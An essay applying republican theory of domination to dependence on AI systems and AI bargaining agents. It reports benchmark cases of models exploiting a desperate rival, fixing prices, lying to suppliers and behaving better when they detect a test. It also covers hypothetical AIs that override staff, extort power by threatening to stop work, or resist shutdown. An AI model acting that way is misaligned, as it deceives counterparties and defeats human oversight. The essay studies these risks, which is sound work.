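Suppose Nora married Torvald gladly and knew the law. She consented once, but his power lasts as long as the marriage, and nothing about the wedding limits how he may use it later. Republicans can accept that her consent was valid. It may well have permitted him to do things that would otherwise have wronged her, but it doesn't protect her if he turns against her.

In *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, Moen (2023) describes an example from Pettit that helps show what kind of consent would prevent domination. A man gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. That evening the man demands it back at once, and the friend refuses. The friend interferes with the man but does not dominate him, because he is following the man's instructions and will return the key the next day.

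Now suppose the man had let the friend decide when, if ever, to give the key back. He would have consented just as freely, but he would no longer control what the friend did. A contract that lets a supplier change its terms whenever it likes resembles this second arrangement.

Consent protects people even less if, like Cohen's workers, they can refuse any one master but not all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Alex Gourevitch, drawing on the nineteenth-century labour movement, calls this condition "structural domination". A worker can be unfree in this way before any employer has hired her.

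### Whether only the odds matter

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that republicans have misunderstood the view that freedom is the absence of interference. On Carter and Kramer's definition, a person is free to do something if nobody prevents her from doing it. But her overall freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to her, and on how likely others are to prevent each combination.

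In an example of Kramer's that Moen retells, a bully called Barry won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has curried favour with him. Ernest eventually gets the apple, but he was never free to eat it without currying favour, so Barry's power has made Ernest less free.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. An employee can criticise her firm or keep quiet, and she can stay in her job or leave, which makes four combinations. Let *q* be the probability that her boss would sack her for criticising the firm. The combination of criticising and staying is open to her with probability 1 − *q*, so her overall freedom is

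3 + (1 − *q*) = 4 − *q*.

With a harsh boss, *q* might be 0.9 and her total 3.1, compared with 0.01 and 3.99 with a kind one. The harsh boss makes her less free even if she keeps quiet and he never sacks anyone. Carter concludes that his definition and the republican one lead to practically the same judgements about who is freer. Jonah Goldwater likewise argues that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference.

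Pettit objected that, if freedom depended only on the probability of interference, people could make themselves free by flattering the powerful. This objection fails against Carter and Kramer, because flattery doesn't make available any combination of actions that excludes flattery. The two sides disagree only about a master who is kind to everyone, whether or not they flatter him. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but never would. It seems odd to call them unfree because he is so strong.

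Pettit replies that there are two reasons to worry about power. One is that somebody may interfere, and this worry should grow with the probability of interference. The other is that somebody is already able to interfere, and this worry remains however unlikely he is to do it. Someone whom strangers might one day organise against has only the first reason to worry. This distinction answers critics who say republicans must think everyone dominates everyone, since any crowd could gang up on any individual. But it doesn't explain why the giant's power should matter if he will certainly never use it.

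Republicans also seem to rely on probability. Laws against assault don't make assault impossible, and some people get away with it. If a law that leaves a 1% chance of interference can protect someone from domination, it is unclear why a master's kindness that leaves the same chance can't. The best answer is that the law gives the person it protects a claim. If someone assaults her, she can demand that the courts act instead of hoping that her attacker will relent. A slave whose master stops being kind has no such claim, because his kindness was only a favour.

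In practice the difference is often small, because kindness is rarely permanent. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a kind master will die, sell up or change his mind. The chance of this happening within 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Even someone who cares only about the odds of interference should therefore want legal protection.

The same dispute arises over people who need care. A nurse who cleans a wound could infect it instead, and Pettit accepts that, without laws, even loving parents would dominate their children. Some feminist philosophers find this view insulting to carers and say that only the abuse of power counts as domination. But on their account, a wife who avoids her husband's temper by constantly flattering him is not dominated as long as the flattery works. It seems better to say that laws against abuse protect the patient from domination, because they stop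 the nurse from harming him with impunity.

### Leaving, having a say and binding the powerful

According to *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control*, Pettit and Lovett think that existing regulation, a free market and a basic income would together be enough to prevent employers from dominating workers. A worker who can afford to leave and has somewhere to go depends little on her boss's kindness. Similarly, suppose a rival offered the hospital the same service for 45 a year and moving the records cost 30. The provider could then charge at most 75 for the next year.

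The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more doubtful about exit. Her *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace* (2022) describes a laissez-faire picture of employment in which workers get something in return for every term the employer wants, such as late hours or an unpleasant task. She thinks real firms are more like governments. The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’* quotes her description of employers' rule as "arbitrary, unaccountable power over those it governs". It also explains that employers often scrutinise and punish what workers do outside work, and that only a small minority of workers can realistically leave.

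Competition also does little to curb practices that every firm shares. If all the warehouses in a town track their workers' movements, a worker who leaves one will be tracked in the next. Alexander Bryan argues in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* that even people with reasonable alternatives may suffer structural domination. Pettit's dialogue with Mantzavinos treats domination in markets as an important gap in republican thought.

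Workplace republicans therefore want workers to have a voice in how firms are run. For instance, elected representatives could veto a new system for tracking staff. Voice works best where people share a complaint. If the provider had 500 customers with a vote each, they could block a price rise that hurt them all, but one hospital with an unusual problem could easily lose the vote.

A third remedy is to bind the powerful with rules. In his earlier work, Lovett held that power is not arbitrary if effective, commonly known rules reliably constrain it, even if the weaker party had no say in them. He imagined a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the group, but its members can no longer do whatever they like. Lovett accepted that such a society could remain deeply oppressive. Pettit also wants the people subject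 to a power to share control over it.

By Lovett's standard, a provider would dominate the hospital less if a public rule required it to charge every hospital exactly 200 than if it could charge anything, although the price would be just as bad. This holds only if the provider can't change the rule by itself. Terms that a provider may rewrite at a month's notice hardly constrain it.

The hospital would probably need more than one of these remedies. A long contract can fix the price, but it can't cover every future change to the software. The managers would need a say in those changes, or a realistic chance of leaving if they disliked them.

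### Digital services

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the developers and deployers of AI systems dominate the people those systems affect in core services such as healthcare and public administration. Maas argues that this is because developers and deployers make the important decisions, the systems are often so opaque that it is hard to hold anyone accountable, and wider social structures make it difficult for people to challenge the results. For example, a patient whose place on a waiting list depends on an AI system may be unable to choose another system or find out why it ranked her as it did.

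Maas's *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025) argues that basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold to account because regulation is ineffective, and that all citizens of modern digital societies are therefore dominated. This view risks making domination so common that we can no longer use it to identify whose situation is worst. Mel, who depends on the city's AI system for her benefits, has a much stronger complaint than someone who depends on an AI system to choose his music.

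Writing about advertising and social media, Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements might give the secret away to his partner. The man has changed his behaviour although nobody has interfered with him. The example is a fair illustration of power without interference, but the stakes are low. Hamilton's worry that technology firms can influence elections without being accountable is more serious.

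Helder (2026), in *Non-domination as a barely fulfillable aspiration under surveillance capitalism*, reports Claire Benn and Seth Lazar's view that collecting personal data on a large scale may harm society, but that it is hard to show a moral harm to any particular user. Helder answers that firms dominate users who give up their data in exchange for services they can hardly do without, though he concedes that direct manipulation can't be shown to dominate individuals.

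Helder counts a power to interfere as arbitrary if it fails to serve the affected person's interests, if she can't contest it, or if she can't hold anyone accountable for it. This test is so broad that many small shops would be exercising arbitrary power whenever they changed their prices. His answer to Benn and Lazar is therefore convincing mainly where users would find it very hard to leave, a condition that Lovett's account requires.

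According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernd Hoeksema thinks an account of digital domination should focus on structures rather than individual agents. On such an account, asking each user for consent does little to reduce a platform's power. If the power comes from owning something that nearly everyone uses, one person's refusal doesn't weaken it, and her agreement gives her no control over what the platform does next. People may also get used to whatever they have to accept, as Tariq did.

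### The firm or the AI

In the dissertation, Maas identifies the people who develop and deploy the AI as those who dominate, but the later paper describes domination as a relation between the AI and the person subject to it.

Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't dominate because they have no will. Sparks and Jayaram think government by algorithm could even reduce domination, since it leaves officials less discretion. But they accept that an algorithm may pass on the will of its makers. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers still need some way to challenge the decisions.

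This seems right about simple systems. Some warehouses use algorithms to assign work and to cut the hours of people who fall behind, and the workers usually can't contest these decisions. If the managers can change the algorithm whenever they like, they dominate the workers through it, much as a landowner might dominate tenants through a steward.

More capable systems are harder to classify. Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He applies this definition to people and organisations, but it doesn't require a living body or consciousness, so an AI system that makes and carries out its own plans could qualify. He also thinks that a dominator must know about its power, so a program that would lock the hospital out of its records because of a hidden fault doesn't dominate anyone. An AI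 agent might dominate the staff if nobody could stop it and it represented locking them out as something it could do. The firm could dominate them too if it could tell the AI what to do.

### An AI that would never misuse its power

Suppose such an AI runs the hospital's records and is reliably disposed never to misuse its power. Carter and Kramer's view then implies that the AI barely reduces the staff's freedom. Republicans usually deny that self-restraint reduces domination, because a kindly master restrains himself and still dominates. Pettit allows an exception for inner obstacles that "disable" someone, as a deep-seated neurosis might.

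After training, the AI may still be able to lock the staff out but always decide against it, like the kindly master. If training has instead made it incapable of locking them out, whatever its other goals, it doesn't dominate them in that respect. The two cases may be hard to tell apart from outside, because the records stay open every day in both. The hospital would be safer if the AI had no permission to lock anyone out and the staff kept their own copy of the records.

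The AI's good character also does not protect the hospital from the provider. If the provider can retrain the AI overnight, the staff still depend on the provider's goodwill.

Now suppose that nobody can retrain the AI, and the staff decide to go back to paper records. The AI correctly predicts that this will cause more mistakes. If it goes on running the system, even for the patients' sake, the staff have lost control of their hospital. By contrast, the friend with the key to the alcohol cupboard returns it the next day because the owner asks for it, even if he thinks the owner would be better off without it. An AI that reliably gave way like this would leave people much freer than one that was merely kind. A republican would still want the staff to be able to switch it off without its cooperation, in case it ever stopped giving way.

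## Leaving AI systems, and the terms AI agents offer

How much power an AI system, or the firm behind it, has over people depends largely on what would happen to them if they stopped using it. For example, being able to switch off an AI records system does a hospital's staff little good if they can no longer do the work themselves and can't find anyone else to do it.

### Skills that fade

In 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study of four Polish clinics that had started to use AI in colonoscopies. The software marks possible growths on a screen while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. The study covered 1,443 examinations that doctors did without the software in the three months before the clinics adopted it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4%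 after it.

The two groups of patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been busier in the second period, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop. But the study was right to measure how well people work once the help is gone. If the doctors did lose skill, a clinic can keep all of them and still do worse work without AI than it did before.

People may also never learn a skill in the first place. In an experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in 2026, 52 software developers, most of them junior, had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things tended to do better than people who just let it write the code.

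Maintaining a skill costs money, but it can pay for itself. Suppose the hospital had kept a few clerks at a cost of 20 a year, and that this cut the cost of doing without the system from 300 to 200. If the provider still took 64% of the surplus, it would charge about 136 instead of 200. After paying the clerks, the hospital would be 44 a year better off, even if they never handled a patient's file.

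### Changing suppliers

Anyone who wants to replace one AI model with another has many to choose from. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, ranks models in *Vending-Bench 2* by how much money they make from running a simulated vending machine for a year. In September 2026, the top ten included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese firm Z.ai. Andon Labs estimated that the best Chinese models were about 111 days behind the best Western ones.

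Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 made about $8,300 in the simulation, roughly as much as Claude Opus 4.6, which had beaten its main rivals in February. A customer who can accept performance a few months behind the best models therefore doesn't have to depend on a single developer. The developer can't withdraw or change a copy that the customer has already downloaded.

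Good models also vary widely in price. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year cost $810 in fees, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $104 and earned 93% as much.

Competition of this kind helps even customers who never switch providers. In an earlier example, a rival offered the hospital the same service for 45, and moving the records cost 30, so the provider could charge at most 75 for the next year. If the rival cut its price to 15, that limit would fall to 45. But 30 of that 45 comes from the cost of moving the records, which cheaper models don't reduce.

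Firms may find it hard to leave an AI system once they have built software around it, trained staff to use it and stored data in the supplier's format. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in a 2025 investigation that fewer than 1% of cloud computing customers changed provider each year. Some of those who stayed were no doubt satisfied, but the authority also found that fees and technical obstacles discouraged switching. Many firms buy their AI through the same providers.

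A customer must also notice that the service has got worse. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, argues that the seller of a hosted model can lower its quality through a setting that buyers can't see, but doesn't prove that any seller has done so. A fixed price would therefore protect the hospital less than it seems to, because a system that made twice as many mistakes for the same 40 would in effect cost more. To detect a decline, the managers could keep a few hundred old records with known answers and run them through the system every month.

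### Models that disappear

Sometimes the supplier ends the arrangement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some users mourned the older model. After loud complaints, OpenAI brought it back within days, but only for paying customers. In February 2026 it removed the model again, this time with about two weeks' notice.

No rival could sell the users the same model, so they protested together and got it back. They had some influence, but OpenAI alone decided whether to restore the model, who could use it and for how long.

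Businesses can lose access too. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, said it had less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

Anthropic had an ordinary commercial reason, and few people would say that a firm must supply its main competitor. Windsurf also had alternatives. It bought capacity from other companies that host Claude and offered its customers a discount on a Google model. But many programmers wanted Claude in particular, and five days was very little time to change its product. The sale to OpenAI fell through, another firm bought Windsurf in July, and direct access returned.

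### Who can leave

As of late 2026, leaving is easy for someone who asks a chatbot for recipes or help with letters, and fairly easy for a software firm that designed its product to work with several models. It is much harder for an organisation like the hospital, which has lost its staff and keeps its data in one supplier's system. Someone attached to an AI companion may have no substitute.

Competition between suppliers can also fail to help the people who depend on the system most. Mel needs the city's AI system to get her benefits, but only the city can switch to another one. If a rival offers a lower price, the city saves the money. Even twenty competing suppliers wouldn't help Mel unless the city considered her interests when choosing between them.

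Many employers still have people to fall back on because AI can't yet replace their staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. As long as models fall short, employers have a reason to keep skilled staff to check and correct the work. That reason will weaken as the models improve, so leaving an AI system could become harder as the systems become more useful.

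### A rival that has run out of stock

AI systems increasingly make deals as well as being the subject of them. Andon Labs' vending simulation gives some evidence of the terms they offer when the other side is desperate.

In the basic version, a model gets $500 and a vending machine. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. The instructions make profit its main goal and its bank balance at the end of the simulated year the only measure of success. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each gets its own score.

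In February 2026, GPT-5.2, playing under the name Owen, ran out of stock. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" and sold it goods at mark-ups of 22% to 75%. Inc. quotes a passage in which Andon Labs listed "taking advantage of a player in a desperate situation" among Claude's worrying actions.

Suppose Opus had paid $1.20 for a drink that Owen could sell for $2.50, a surplus of $1.30. At a mark-up of 22%, Opus gains 26 cents and Owen gains $1.04. At 75%, Opus gains 90 cents and Owen gains 40 cents. In both cases Owen is better off than with an empty machine, so if this is exploitation, it is mutually advantageous.

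A mark-up of 75% is not outrageous in itself, since a vending machine that charges $2.50 for a drink bought for $1.50 adds 67%. Opus had not emptied Owen's machine either, so it resembles the passer-by who finds someone in difficulty, though with much less at stake. But it is troubling that Opus treated Owen's need as a reason to charge more, because it might do the same to a clinic that had run out of bandages.

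### Making a competitor dependent

An early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, went beyond waiting for a rival to run out and turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer when Andon Labs tested it in the Arena, according to a summary titled *Andon Labs*. The agents in that test were told in their instructions that all but the most profitable would be shut down.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a similar plan by Claude Fable 5 in June. The plan was to profit from sales to a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and to use this position to dictate his prices. This resembles the case of the provider that charges the hospital little for three years so that it will dismiss its staff. The competitor would be free to refuse each sale, but the plan would work best if he didn't know about it.

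Claude Opus 4.8, released shortly before Fable 5, behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no case in which it used control over supplies against a competitor, something earlier Claude models had done. It still fixed prices and threatened rivals with a price war if they broke the agreement. When it rejected a dishonest plan, its reason usually seemed to be the risk of getting caught, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

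In July, Claude Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that Claude offered its rivals discounts on bulk orders if they followed its retail prices. A rival that accepted would get cheaper stock but lose control over what it charged. If it then stopped looking for other suppliers, the condition would be harder to refuse the next time.

The agents could complain to a management address, but no one ever acted on the complaints. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how Sol persuaded the others to sell drinks for at least $2.15 and then charged $2.14 itself. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol asked the management to punish it. But Opus broke the most truces, with 11 against two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven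 AI Risks* (2026). In Pettit's terms, the agents could interfere with one another with impunity.

Customers were in an even weaker position, because they had already paid. Over six games, Opus 5 refunded them $8.54, while Sol refunded $655 and still finished first.

Price-fixing is the behaviour for which Andon Labs gives the clearest counts:

| Claude model | Release (2026) | Games | Games with price-fixing |
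|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May | 12 | 4 |
| Fable 5 | June | 12 | 9 |
| Opus 5 | July | 6 | 6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 4 | 0 |

The opponents differed, and the first two rows come from other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, so the table can't show a precise trend. The numbers are also small. If Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were equally likely to fix prices, a gap as large as the one between 4 and 9 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

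Opus 5.5 considered fixing prices about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it lied to suppliers. In one game it was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its existing supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price without knowing that Opus's fallback was to keep paying $1.35. Andon Labs also caught GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 lying to suppliers.

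### What a game can show

The natural defence of these models is that they were playing a game. Their instructions were to make money, and a competent human player might also take advantage of a rival who had run out of stock. The models' behaviour in a game may not carry over to real business, just as people who bluff at poker don't necessarily cheat their customers.

The defence is somewhat persuasive, but the models didn't need to be dishonest to follow the instructions. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model, an average of $15,515, and according to Andon Labs it never lied. Businesses will also give real agents much the same instruction to increase profits, often without listing everything the agents mustn't do.

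A harder problem is that some models identified their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". It also called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation" but proposed it later in the same game. Recognizing that nobody would get hurt may have made it more likely to misbehave.

The same knowledge can make a model behave better. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, recognised the vending test and remembered details from the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, ordered too little to get wholesale prices, and came twelfth. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a programming task that it could cheat on. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% with an added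 line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

This makes good conduct in a simulation weaker evidence than bad conduct. A model that exploits a desperate rival has shown that it can think of doing so and will sometimes choose to, whereas one that treats the rival fairly may have done so only because it realised it was being watched. The vending games are therefore a good reason to check what real purchasing agents do, but we can't use them to estimate how often such agents will take advantage of people.

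### Unequal agents

People may soon send AI agents to bargain for them, and some will have better agents than others. The vending results suggest this could matter a lot. Claude Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. Suppose two otherwise identical shops sell a drink for $2.50, but one shop's agent buys it for 90 cents and the other's for $1.80. The first shop makes $1.60 on each drink and the second makes 70 cents.

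*The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 paper by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, paired language models of unequal ability as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. The results depended heavily on which model represented which side, and some agents overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals.

In Project Deal, which Anthropic described in 2026, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Employees with a stronger model got better deals on average, but those with a weaker one didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They were trading small items with colleagues, so a bad bargain cost them little. A tenant could lose much more if a weaker model negotiated her rent, and she might not notice either.

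Rich people have long hired better lawyers, and courts still hold their opponents to what they sign. The tenant's consent is probably valid too, since she chose to let the agent act for her. But a person who hires a cheap lawyer usually knows it. If the tenant thinks her agent is as good as her landlord's, she has no reason to look for a better one or to ask a friend to read the lease. Her position is even worse if the landlord's company also supplies her agent.

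### Developers' rules on dependence

Some developers include rules about dependence in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, discourages the company's models from isolating users or making them emotionally reliant.

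The test of reflection makes sense for someone who can still compare her present life with the alternative. It works less well for Tariq, who turned against the benefits clerks only after they were gone and would now happily endorse relying on the system.

These rules also cover what the model does in conversation, but much of the power over users lies outside those conversations. Anthropic could raise Claude's price or withdraw the model even if Claude followed every line about healthy reliance. Neither company's rules on reliance promise users a year's notice or a copy of the model.

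Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a deal, but not represent their interests. Opus 5.5 broke this rule when it invented prices for its suppliers, so a published rule doesn't guarantee how a model will act. Instructions for a particular job may help. TechRepublic describes the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which AI models managed other AI models. A clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

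But an instruction against coercion might not have stopped Opus 5 from offering its rivals bulk discounts. They could have refused and bought their stock elsewhere, so the offers weren't coercive under most of the theories of coercion.

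## Rules that make an AI ask permission

Developers can't list in advance everything an AI mustn't do to people, so some writers on AI safety propose a boundary around each person that an AI may not cross without her permission. They have tried to define this boundary mathematically, so that an AI could recognise it without first learning everything the person cares about.

### Drawing the line

The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls such a line a boundary, meaning an approximate causal separation between two regions. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border (quoted in Chris Lakin's overview *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, 2023).

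Critch's formal definition divides the world at each moment into a person's inside, her environment, and the boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part, her senses, which the environment mostly controls, and an active part, her speech and movements, which she mostly controls. The environment should affect her only through the passive part, as when a lamp affects her thoughts through her eyes, and she should affect the environment only through the active part. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two other sets in this way a Markov blanket. Critch's version is directed, because influence enters through the passive part and leaves through the active part.

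Let *V* be the state of her inside, *A* and *P* the active and passive parts of her boundary, and *E* the environment. *V′* and *A′* are her inside and her actions a moment later. Nothing gets in except through her senses if

*I*(*V′*, *A′* ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells us about another. In words, once we know what is going on inside her, what she is doing and what she perceives, the rest of the world tells us nothing more about what she will think or do next. Real boundaries always leak a little, since viruses get in, so a violation is a matter of how much gets through.

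Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, suggests that keeping people safe may largely mean keeping their physical and mental boundaries intact. Nobody can kill a woman without breaking through her physical boundary, or manipulate her without breaking through her mental one. Lakin presents this as a bare minimum, because an intact boundary doesn't bring her anything good.

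An advantage of this approach is that an AI wouldn't need to know what a person wants. Tariq may have stopped missing the benefits clerks only because they were gone, but the AI would still need his permission to access his bank statements.

David Dalrymple hopes to use boundaries in his plan to make AI safe, for which he obtained about £50 million from the British government. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written exchange with Lakin, he says he wants to express in formal terms that an AI should not harm people or disrespect their autonomy, and ideally should not exclude them from cooperation. He adds that people need some way to open their own boundaries, because otherwise an overzealous AI guard would stop a surgeon from removing a tumour even when the patient had consented to the operation.

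### What the permission rule covers

Together these ideas suggest a permission rule: an AI may affect what lies within a person's boundary only with that person's consent.

How much the rule protects her depends on what the boundary includes. If it includes only her body, an AI could take her house without asking. Lakin thinks it may be possible to define boundaries for property too. Dalrymple is willing to extend the idea to institutions, so we can suppose that a hospital's boundary includes its records.

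The rule has gaps however far the boundary extends. When a reader of Lakin's post asked about some difficult cases, Dalrymple replied that someone who destroys all your food sources without touching you almost surely hasn't crossed your boundary. Dalrymple said the same of someone who withholds a cure while you are dying, or who offers you a bad trade knowing you will accept it because of an advertisement you have just seen. Dalrymple concluded that developers would have to add some positive goals, such as providing food and clean water.

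He thought that someone who encloses your house in concrete while you are inside probably crosses your boundary, because people can normally walk down the street and you no longer can. But he added that if you were already effectively a prisoner, more concrete would not be a further crossing. This is worrying for anyone in a dependent position, because the worse their situation already is, the fewer of an AI's possible actions count as violations.

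### An AI that stops work

A comment on Lakin's overview describes an AI that automates the whole economy. The AI waits until people have completely lost the ability to run things themselves, then suddenly stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive, and they die. The commenter argued that the AI would have respected everyone's boundaries throughout.

People could have agreed to every step by which they became dependent on the AI. Farmers could have leased their land to it and factories could have hired it, with everyone paying less than before. When the AI stops working, it does nothing to anybody, so it doesn't need permission, however strictly we define valid consent.

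Lakin tentatively replied that stopping might break a promise. If Alice promises Bob something, he plans around it. If she then withdraws it on terms they had not agreed on, she has in effect stolen from him, and theft crosses a boundary. This is a good answer where there was a promise. For example, a firm that has contracted to run a hospital's records system until April must not switch it off in January.

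But an AI could take over an economy without promising anything. It could sell its services one year at a time and state in every contract that it might not renew. The hospital's provider made no promise beyond the first three years either. An AI that planned to stop selling its services would have good reason to avoid promises.

Letting people rely on you could plausibly amount to a promise if the AI told the farmers that they would never need their tractors again. This is much less plausible if the AI advised them every year to keep their tractors, and they sold them anyway because their competitors had cut costs by selling theirs. We may still think, as Goodin would, that the AI owes them something because they depend on it. But then their dependence explains the duty without any need for the boundary.

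A promise to continue working wouldn't settle the terms, either. An AI that wanted power might offer to keep working for another year in return for control of the police. People would probably agree, since otherwise they would starve, and the permission rule would then allow the AI to take over the police. If we treated consent given under such pressure as invalid, the AI would have to leave the police alone, but it would still be free to stop work, and that freedom makes its demand hard to refuse.

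### Libertarian rules and the night watchman

The philosopher William D'Alessandro pointed out that rules based on boundaries closely resemble libertarian ethics, and he advised their supporters to read Nozick and the literature on non-domination before reinventing those ideas. On both views, each person has a protected sphere that others may enter only with her consent, and their duties to her are mostly duties to stay out. Critics of Nozick's Chamberlain argument object that fair steps can lead to an unfair result. Because the permission rule has the same structure, the objection applies to it too. Nozick at least denied that the owner of the only water hole could charge whatever he liked, but the permission rule has no such limit.

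In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that moral rules and safe behaviour are less closely connected than many people had hoped. The stopped economy is an extreme example, because everybody dies even though the AI keeps to its rule.

Nozick's minimal state is often called a night-watchman state, because it does little more than protect people from violence and theft. According to *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), Dalrymple suggested in 2022 that a single very powerful AI should act as a night watchman for the world. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, arrived at a similar idea independently and worked it out in more detail. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.)

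Neyman's AI would keep the peace between countries and leave ordinary crime to governments. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival AIs that it couldn't trust. It would also go beyond guarding boundaries by preventing extortion and rejecting premature claims to outer space. For example, it would stop the United States from threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. To illustrate a premature claim to space, Neyman imagines a treaty in 1700 that gives other powers parts of Canada and England the rest of the Milky Way. He thinks we should consider it illegitimate because the parties didn't realise how much they were giving up and couldn't speak for people living later.

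The reasoning about the treaty could also apply to a generation that hands its economy to an AI, since those people could hardly know what they were giving up or speak for their grandchildren. The ban on extortion would help dependent people less, because a firm that stops working for a customer who won't pay has an ordinary commercial reason, while the only reason to draw the pictures would be to put pressure on someone.

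A commenter on Neyman's proposal pointed out that countries now bargain knowing that war is the last resort. If an AI made war impossible, much would depend on what happened when talks failed. For resources on Earth, the fallback might be existing property rights, but for unclaimed resources in space, somebody would have to choose one. A peacekeeping AI couldn't avoid this choice by being neutral, because the fallback strongly affects the terms each side will accept.

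Everyone would also depend on the night watchman itself. Neyman suggests that the major powers should be able to change its duties or retire it, but only by consensus, and it would resist any other attempt to shut it down. A single major power that liked the arrangement could therefore keep it in place.

### The hospital's three decisions

People can end up dependent in this way without an AI planning it. Suppose the hospital's records system follows the permission rule perfectly, and that the hospital used to spend 100 a year on its records, all of it on staff. The table shows what the managers faced at each decision.

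| Decision | Year's cost if they go ahead | Year's cost if they don't | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the system, expecting to let the staff go | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Dismiss the staff once the system works | 40 | 140 | 100 |
| Renew the contract at 200 | 200 | 300 | 100 |

The AI asks permission before it handles any records, at the start and again at the renewal, and the managers agree each time. It doesn't need permission for the dismissals, because the managers carry them out. Every decision is better than the alternative available at the time. Yet in the fourth year the hospital pays 100 more than it would have paid if it had never adopted the system, and its early savings run out during the fifth year.

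The managers are not being inconsistent. Refusing the renewal would not take them back to where they began, because their fallback has changed. Let *f*₀ be the yearly cost of the fallback at the start, *f* its cost at the renewal, and *p* the price. The managers will accept any *p* below *f*. Compared with never having adopted the system, they then lose *p* − *f*₀ a year, which can be anything up to

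*f* − *f*₀ = 300 − 100 = 200.

The managers compare *p* with *f* when they decide whether to consent, and an AI that follows the permission rule has no reason to consider *f*₀. The only limit on the hospital's loss is therefore how dependent it has become.

### Whether prudence would have saved them

A defender of the rule could answer that prudent managers would have foreseen this, and that managers who could have kept some staff or insisted on a longer contract but did neither are partly to blame.

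Prudence does help, but prudent people still take good risks. Over ten years, keeping records by hand would cost the hospital 1,000. The system will cost 400 if the price stays at 40, and 1,020 if the price jumps to 200 after the third year and the managers rebuild at once. Let *q* be the chance of the jump. Adopting the system is cheaper on average if

400(1 − *q*) + 1,020*q* < 1,000,

which holds whenever *q* is below about 97%. Managers who were 90% sure that the provider would raise its price to 200 should still have signed.

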